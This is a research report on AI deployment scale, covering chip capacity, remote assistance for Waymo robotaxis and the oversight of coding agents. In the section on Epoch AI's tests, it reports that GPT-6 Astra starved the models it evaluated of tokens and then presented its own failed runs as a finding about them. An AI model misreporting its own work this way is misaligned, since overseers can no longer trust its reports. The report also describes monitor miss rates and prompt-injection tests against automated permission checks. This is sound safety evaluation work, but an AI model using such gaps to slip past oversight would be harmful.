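The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the result against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which implies 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors.

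OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 behind the estimate of 7 million workers. With everything else unchanged, OpenAI could have run about 13 million AI workers by the end of 2025. Its computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and another quadrupling in 2026 would bring the number to about 50 million by the end of that year. If all five developers split their chips as OpenAI did, together they could have run about 45 million at the end of 2025. These figures are this report's own extrapolations and are at least as uncertain as the original estimate.

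The five developers use well under half of the world's AI chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest runs open-weight language models, generates images and video, or chooses which adverts and posts people see. A worldwide count of potential AI workers therefore includes many chips already in profitable use, such as those that rank Instagram posts, which Meta will not switch to running agents unless agents earn it more.

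### Cheaper tokens on more expensive chips

In 2026, token prices fell by more than half while the cost of renting the chips that produce them rose. Hourly rents for AI chips had risen about 30% by May. Nvidia said on its November earnings call that the rent for its B300 chip had risen more than 60% since launch, and that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for the older Hopper generation (which includes the H100) at twice the original price. This account of the call comes from DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a Chinese news summary that a language model wrote.

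Token prices and chip rents can move in opposite directions because of a third quantity, the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour:

chip cost per million tokens = hourly rent / millions of tokens per chip-hour

If rent rises 30% and the price of a token falls 60%, a chip has to produce 3.25 times as many tokens to keep rent at the same share of the seller's revenue. Smaller models, better software and reusing stored input help raise output, but the length of the input matters even more. At a rent of $10 an hour, Epoch AI's capacity figures imply a chip cost of about $0.47 per million output tokens when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, and about $19 when they are 128,000. At $19 per million, an AI worker that needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day costs about $15 to $150 a day in chip rent.

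Token prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. That may be right, but chip rents and token prices alone can't establish it, because neither shows how many more tokens each chip now produces.

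The two trends may have the same cause. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that token costs had fallen almost 60% since May, and that this had stimulated so much use that cloud providers had no spare capacity. If growth in use more than offsets the chip time saved per token, cheaper tokens push chip rents up.

GPU rental prices may have stopped rising. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The same month, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85, and reported that the two prices had moved in opposite directions within a week.

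Measures of rent are also rough. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A shift between long and short contracts could look like a change in demand.

### Memory chips, power and money

High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, but supply can still grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The third-quarter shipments alone had more computing power than all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

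The chips also need electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.5 million American homes, and the company expects its capacity to reach the low double digits in gigawatts in 2027. If it reached 12 gigawatts, its power use would have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025. Its computing power would grow faster than its power use because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Money is likely to become the tightest limit. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of global output, and it consumes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out. In the United States, investment in AI data centres and their equipment had doubled to 1.4% of GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

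So far OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%, with little left to take. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry's spending to more than double every year. Spending that doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world output.

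Investors would want revenue on that scale. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the chips made through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, sales would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either customers will buy far more than the trend suggests, some chips will sit idle, or prices will fall. If prices were 60–80% lower, those chips could all be busy but bring in only $1 trillion. Many more agents would then be at work, and investors would earn much lower returns.

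Borrowing is also getting more expensive, and Phillips reports that opposition to data-centre construction was an issue in November's American elections. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded in 2025 that the main trends could probably continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons those trends might change.

### What a worker count leaves out

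A count of AI workers based on chips running at full capacity around the clock is too high, because customers don't spread their requests evenly. 01.me therefore assumes that cloud services use half their capacity, which halves the count. Failed attempts reduce the number of AI workers further.

It may also be impossible to divide a job among millions of AI workers. A July 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on how much work can be done in parallel could hold back automated AI research, even with millions of virtual researchers.

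Actual token use seems to be far below what the chips could supply. Exponential View estimates that use across all providers is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. If that count includes input, and inputs are eight times as long as outputs, providers generate about 560 million tokens per second. This is 3% of the 20 billion per second that the Blackwell chips alone could generate with inputs of that length. With the longest inputs, the share is about 8%.

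Yet chip rents probably wouldn't have risen if over 90% of the chips had been idle. Training, experiments and recommendation systems occupy a lot of them, and many customers use models that are probably much larger than Kimi. So most of the seemingly unused capacity is already doing other work, and companies could redirect it to agents if agents earned more. How much they redirect will depend on which paid work agents can do well enough to take over.

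None of the models that Epoch AI has tested on its own staff's work, including the six that Hong tried in November, has yet met the standard for employees. According to Mantell and Stewart, the October round had 11 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI was happy to hand over the task.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that call for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a manager who read only the summary could easily have believed.

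Any of these drafts would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it. An AI worker that produces a draft every few minutes is still limited by how fast someone can find and fix its mistakes. But the test is small and covers only one research organisation's work, and other workplaces may have more jobs that need less judgement.

Epoch AI has also removed the task of making basic charts from the test, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score and hides the fact that automation tends to arrive one task at a time. Once models can do a task, enough chips already exist to do it in enormous quantities.

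## Robotaxis: how many vehicles one remote assistant can cover

Robotaxis already run the way many companies would like to run AI agents, with the machines working on their own and a small group of people helping when a vehicle sends a request. *Advice, not control* (2026), by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that on 17 February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is a supervision ratio of about 43 vehicles per assistant.

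The fleet was providing over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour an assistant spent on duty. But the ratio of cars to assistants on duty overstates how many cars each employee supports. Filling one post around the clock takes about four people working 40-hour weeks, so keeping 70 assistants on duty requires employing nearly 300, or one for about every ten cars. That count also leaves out the staff who talk to riders and fetch stranded cars, and some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any time.

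The fleet has grown since then. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Collins (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, gave an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. With 20,000 cars, 70 assistants would each cover about 286. To keep the ratio at 43 cars per assistant, Waymo would need about 470 assistants on duty.

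### What the assistants do

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote assistants, and one of them answers. The answer is advice that the car's software can reject. The assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the emergency services.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's specialists cannot steer or brake its driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, it should still be able to pull over safely.

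Most of the other companies described similar arrangements. Tesla is the main exception, because its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. Zoox tracks how busy its remote assistants are and takes robotaxis out of service if the assistants have too much to do.

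Only Waymo said how many assistants it had on duty, though its letter to Markey lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among its trade secrets. In the same letter, Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen over time and that staffing will follow, so it evidently doesn't plan to hire assistants in proportion to its fleet.

China's transport ministry instead set a minimum in its December 2023 trial guidelines, which called for at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed at least 1,000 operators. Such a rule guarantees spare staff for emergencies, but it also prevents a company from cutting staff below that ratio as its cars improve.

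### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

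Suppose a car drives for 79 minutes between requests, and each request takes one minute of an assistant's time. The fan-out, or the number of cars one assistant can cover, is then 80. If better software doubles the driving time to 158 minutes, the fan-out rises to 159, so the same staff can cover about twice as many cars. Halving the time per request to 30 seconds has the same effect.

Fan-out may grow more slowly than the number of requests falls, because engineers tend to fix the easy problems first. At Motional, another of the seven companies, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. If the remaining requests are harder, each will take longer. For example, a car that made nine easy requests of 30 seconds and one hard request of five minutes every ten hours would use 9.5 minutes of help. Eliminating the easy requests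 would cut the number of requests by 90%, but the car would still use five minutes of help, so fan-out would only about double, from 63 to 120.

Olsen and Goodrich also point out that neglect time can be misleading. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so people can ignore it for longer, even though it gets less done. Users also often noticed a robot heading into a dead end before the robot detected any problem.

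Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine spends waiting for a person:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help or is busy with another one. If each car in the first example waits one minute for an answer, the fan-out drops from 80 to about 40.

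Cummings and Mitchell tested this with a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice problems. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, that number fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit would reduce the 80 cars to 56 even if no car had to wait.

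In the earlier simulations reviewed, one person could control at most 12 aircraft or eight ground vehicles. Waymo's figure of 43 vehicles per assistant is much higher, probably in part because its cars signal when they need help and its assistants don't have to plan each trip. But 43 is a staffing ratio, not a measurement of how many vehicles one assistant can handle. The number an assistant can handle could be well above 43 if assistants spend much of their time waiting for requests.

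### When the cars all ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

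Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled at a conference with California regulators in January. Waymo gave the figures three weeks later in a regulatory filing. Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

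Over those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of cases, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it in the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates how often cars were waiting for an assistant.

A few stalled cars can still do a lot of harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three of them hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and at least one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge had also overwhelmed a second group of staff.

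A simplified example shows how quickly a comfortable ratio of cars to assistants can fail. A company has 800 cars and 20 assistants, or 40 cars for each assistant. As before, each car drives for 79 minutes between requests and needs one minute of help. An average of ten requests arrive each minute, and the assistants can answer 20, so they are busy half the time. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in only about one minute in 600.

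Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The fan-out falls to (10 + 1)/1 = 11, so 20 assistants can keep only 220 cars going, and the other 580 are stopped in the road. Since the assistants answer 20 requests a minute, each car waits about 29 minutes for its turn. About 360 cars are already waiting after the first ten minutes.

A six-hour outage once a year would raise the company's average number of requests by less than 1%, so it would be barely noticeable in the annual figures.

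Hiring for the worst case would be expensive. The company would need 73 assistants working constantly to handle the surge, or about 104 to keep them under the 70% limit. If the cars could cross dark traffic lights without contacting an assistant, the fan-out would return to 80 and the original 20 assistants would be enough.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests for remote assistance. It can now mark an area as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes its product director as saying that cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that have lost power. Waymo has also set up alerts for sudden increases in requests so that it can act sooner. These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood could cause cars to request help with different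 problems, for which Waymo may not have a fix.

Outside experts thought the company should have been prepared. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the paper on waiting times, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that California often loses power.

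### What the companies would not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often people help their cars, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. We can infer very little about this frequency from the staffing ratio. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants working constantly could give up to 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. If they gave one every 300 miles instead, they would be idle most of the time. Both rates are consistent with 43 cars per assistant, but at the higher rate the assistants would have no capacity left for a surge.

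Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the car resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to publishing the raw count, but not to publishing the number of requests that people answer or the share of the day assistants are busy. Regulators would learn much more from either figure than from the ratio of cars to assistants.

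Markey's office also objects that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where the median one-way signal delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 from American centres. The delay probably matters little when assistants only give advice, because they take seconds to answer and the car remains in control. It would matter more if they drove the car remotely, because research cited by Markey's office suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds.

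Bad advice may be a bigger problem than slow advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although all the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions. We can't tell from one case how common such errors are, and Waymo treats its records of remote-assistance incidents as confidential.

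### From cars to office agents

Many office and coding agents also ask for help, for instance to clarify an instruction or get approval for a risky command. The fan-out formula applies to these requests too, and so does the danger of a surge. If a thousand agents use the same model and database, one change to the database could leave all of them needing help in the same minute. A firm that had staffed for the average day would then have a long queue of requests.

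Waiting is often less of a problem for an AI agent than for a car, since a paused agent doesn't block a street. But some agents can't stop safely at every point. An agent that stops after updating half of a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started.

The biggest difference between robotaxis and office agents is that a stuck car is usually easy to notice, because it stops and passengers and other drivers see it. An office agent can finish a job badly without asking for help, as GPT-6 Astra did when it reported its own failed test runs as a finding about other models. When that happens, nobody knows that the agent's neglect time has ended.

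Robotaxis also have a public safety record. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. Regulators can use crash data to judge whether one remote assistant for every 43 cars is enough. Few offices have a comparable count of the errors their AI agents make, so a person has to check the agents' work.

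Time spent reading an agent's finished work counts as interaction time, and it can greatly reduce the fan-out, the number of agents one person can cover. Suppose an agent works for two hours and asks questions that take three minutes in total to answer. The fan-out is 41, close to Waymo's ratio. If a person also spends 20 minutes checking the finished work, the fan-out falls to about six. Making the agent more independent would then help very little, because even if it never asked a question, one person could still cover only seven.

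## Coding agents: who checks the work as output grows

Programmers have handed more work to AI agents than any other profession, so software has some of the best records of who checks that work. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer API. Software teams were already checking changes through pull requests long before agents arrived. A programmer proposes a change to the shared code, a colleague reads it, and the team merges it once the colleague is satisfied. This works well as long as writing a change takes longer than reading it, which is often no longer true.

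### How fast output has grown

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Montoro (2026) points out that the company did not define "contribution," which could mean a single line or a whole set of changes. It also did not disclose how much of the code reaches users without human edits.

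According to The Decoder, Anthropic had put the increase in output per engineer since 2024 at eightfold for the second quarter. Unless the company changed how it counted, output per engineer therefore grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

Merged changes grew about as fast. Anthropic averaged around 2,500 a day in May and over 30,000 in September, a 12-fold rise in four months (Anthropic, 2026). *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026) describes how engineers had to replace Git, the standard software for tracking changes, across the entire codebase. Automated testing came under strain too. In *Agentic coding is straining CI*, Anthropic reports that its test jobs multiplied 25-fold in six months, and that engineers patched the system for choosing tests three times before they found a lasting solution.

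Output has grown much less at other organisations. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how a software company set out to double its productivity in a year and roughly doubled the number of changes it merged on its busiest weekdays.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews research on coding agents, including a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved changes), but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Commits per release therefore rose about 2.2-fold (2.8/1.3). Some of the extra commits may have gone into bigger releases, and others may never have reached users. Bhati attributes the gap between commits and releases to a bottleneck in reviewing, testing and releasing software. If that is right, a lot of these developers' code has been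 held back by a shortage of checking rather than released unchecked.

### How people supervise an agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user had turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users relied on full automatic approval more often, with the share rising from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

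Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

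Interruptions are only a loose measure of how many errors people catch. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The study has other limits:

- The experienced users were unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and may have been more trusting from the start.
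- Asking for permission was the default setting. Part of the shift could be people getting round to changing a setting they disliked.
- Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if people watched no more closely.
- Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the sessions themselves.

Complex work got less supervision. Anthropic also sampled about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But companies may review the finished work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Only 0.8% of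 the actions appeared irreversible.

The agent also decides when to involve a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. As with robotaxis, relying on the agent to ask works only if it recognises that it has a problem.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

In August 2026, Claude Code stopped asking most individual users and small teams to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check examines each action instead and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

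The change applied to new sessions from 14 August, unless the user had already chosen another default. Large companies could opt in. In October Anthropic announced it would extend the new default to most of its other apps. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in OpenAI's Codex called Auto-review, which passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

Before the change, users approved 97% of permission prompts, though the newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. But users do push back when asked about something they care about. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work.

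Many users had already stopped looking at permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and almost half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had rules that in effect allowed any command. The automated check gave these users a check where they previously had none.

To compare the automated check with manual review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The automated check then judged the same commands. Anthropic's published totals imply this breakdown:

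| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Adding a person behind the check would have raised that only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands it missed. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

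The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people working on real projects may be more careful. The test also measured only one kind of error. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands its check would have stopped. At Gusto, an early adopter of auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, which is some indirect evidence that the check doesn't block too much.

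The number of dangerous commands that get through also depends on how many commands agents run. In this test, people missed 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the automated check did. If agents ran 7.8 times as many commands and the same share were dangerous, the automated check would let through as many as people did before. If the number of commands grew at the pace of Anthropic's merges between May and September, that would take a little over three months.

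Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one auto-mode session in 100 but only one manual session in 300, serious harm would turn up in 0.024% of all auto-mode sessions and 0.021% of manual ones, which reverses the result. Anthropic doesn't give the actual flagging rates.

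Two outside organisations tested the automated check for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. None of its 720 attacks on three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so the automated check had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automated checks in general. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%.

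On this evidence, replacing the prompts was probably an improvement for most users, mainly because the prompts had been a very poor safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Who reads the finished code

An automated check on commands can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it doesn't establish that the agent's code is correct. Teams rely on code review and tests for that.

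Bhati cites research at Google, where the author of an average change spends about 60 minutes actively working to get it through review, not counting the reviewer's time. At that rate, Anthropic's 2,500 merges a day in May would have taken about 310 people a full working day, and its 30,000 a day in September would have taken 3,750 people. Anthropic's changes may be smaller than Google's, and Claude can do much of the author's part, but people evidently cannot review each change as they did before.

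Anthropic had run into this problem well before September. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes review as a bottleneck and reports that customers' developers skim many pull requests. Code output per Anthropic engineer had tripled over the previous year. In response, Anthropic had a team of agents review nearly every change, and the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

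More comments should mean that reviewers catch more bugs, but the number of comments doesn't show how many. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change before it can merge. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, a retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs.

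Growth in output can quickly cancel the benefit of catching a third of the bugs that people miss. If each change is as likely as before to contain such a bug, 50% more changes would bring the number that get through back to where it started (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). With 12 times as many changes, eight times as many of these bugs would get through. To keep the number constant at that volume, the reviewer would have to catch 11 out of 12, or each change would have to contain far fewer bugs. Anthropic's staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code, which suggests that the bug rate has not fallen that far.

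Nobody on Anthropic's Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to the company's account of its code review in InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Claude now writes about nine-tenths of the team's code, and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In an interview that Willison published, an Anthropic employee says 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests come from Claude Tag, an agent that works from the team's chat channels.

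Interruption rates understate how often people correct coding agents, according to data from outside Anthropic. In SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real coding-agent sessions described by Bhati, users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agent in 44% of turns, about five times the interruption rate of experienced Claude Code users. The SWE-chat figure is probably higher because it includes objections made after the agent has stopped. Only 44% of agent-written code survived into users' commits, so users were filtering the output heavily.

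That filtering was uneven. In 41% of the sessions, agents wrote nearly all of the code users committed. Agent-written code in the dataset also had more security vulnerabilities than human-written code.

A 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a Google research programme, found a similar trade-off among whole organisations. Those that used AI more delivered software faster but less reliably. The survey can't show that AI caused the lower reliability, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

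Tests can replace some of the reading. Osmani describes a shift from people verifying the work themselves to relying on evidence the agent supplies, such as passing tests and screenshots. But passing tests are weak evidence if the agent also wrote them. In a 2026 study that Bhati cites, agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved, and many of the tests displayed what the code did without checking that it was right.

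Meta dealt with a similar problem by keeping an AI-written test only if it ran, passed reliably and covered code that existing tests had missed. In one trial, 75% of the generated tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests that the system later recommended across Meta.

Bhati also warns that if one model writes a change and another approves it, there may be no independent evidence that the change is right, since the two could share the same blind spots. Requiring a person to read every line would avoid this but would limit output to what people can read. Bhati therefore recommends matching the review to the risk. A documentation fix might need only a quick automated check, while a high-risk change would also need separate security scans, approval from the person responsible for that code and a trial release to a few users.

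### Has oversight moved or thinned out?

Anthropic argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Its usage data fit that view fairly well. Experienced users approve less and interrupt more, and users reject plans 13 times as often as single commands. Plans deserve close attention because a mistake in one affects everything the agent does next.

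The same data could also mean that people are checking less of the work. A user who has stopped reading approval prompts will also turn on automatic approval, and may interrupt more often only because mistakes are more visible in longer, harder jobs. People are also less involved in complex tasks, which is hard to explain if they pay most attention to the riskiest work, unless companies check those tasks at the end.

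Software has taken over most of the oversight of single commands from people, and it does the job better. People at Anthropic almost certainly give each finished code change less attention than they used to. If the same people spent the same total time on review in September as in May, each change got a twelfth as much time. That could still be acceptable if most changes are trivial and people concentrate on the rest.

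The most direct test would be to measure, at each level of risk, the share of changes that teams merge without any person reading them. If human review has shifted to the riskiest changes, that share should be high for spelling corrections and close to zero for code that handles payments or passwords. If review has declined across the board, the share will be rising for both. Google's time per change and Anthropic's share of changes with comments cannot distinguish between these two cases.

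Data on how long changes wait for review would also help show who checks them. If the same staff still read everything, a 12-fold rise in output should create a long queue. A short queue would mean that they are reading less of each change or leaving more changes to software.

Companies could also repeat the vendor's experiment with finished code. They would plant known errors, some trivial and some serious, in a sample of pull requests, record who caught each one, and remove any uncaught errors before release. If reviewers caught most of the serious errors even as output grew, that would be good evidence that they were spending their time well.

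The final test of ag-written code is whether its defects reach users. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records of Claude Code sessions with records of what happened to the code on GitHub. Data like these could show whether teams later have to undo more of the code that agents wrote during long unsupervised stretches.

Researchers could also use the staggered introduction of auto mode to measure its effect. Small teams got it by default in August, while large companies had to opt in for at least a few more weeks. Researchers could compare how the number of urgent fixes changed in each group. If the two groups had been following similar trends before August, an extra rise or fall among the small teams would be evidence of auto mode's effect. The comparison should count total defects as well as defects per change, because users of auto mode at companies that have adopted it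 ship about 25% more pull requests.

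## How far deployment could outrun oversight

Anthropic merged 12 times as many code changes a day in September as in May, and no company can hire and train reviewers at that pace. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the rest of the economy will face the same problem. More computing power makes it cheaper to have AI do a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on people, who have limited time and take years to become experts. They expect competition to push firms into using unchecked work.

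### Why a firm might skip the check

Catalini and colleagues give each task two costs. In words, their formulas are

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Knowledge includes public information and a firm's private data. The feedback delay is the time it takes to discover an error, from milliseconds for code that won't compile to years for a venture capital investment. If computing power doubles, the cost to automate halves and the cost to verify stays the same. Experienced experts check faster but charge more, so hiring them doesn't always make checking cheaper.

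A firm can safely hand a task to AI if the AI does it for less than a person's wage and a person can check the work for less than the firm is willing to spend. Tasks that meet only the first condition fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

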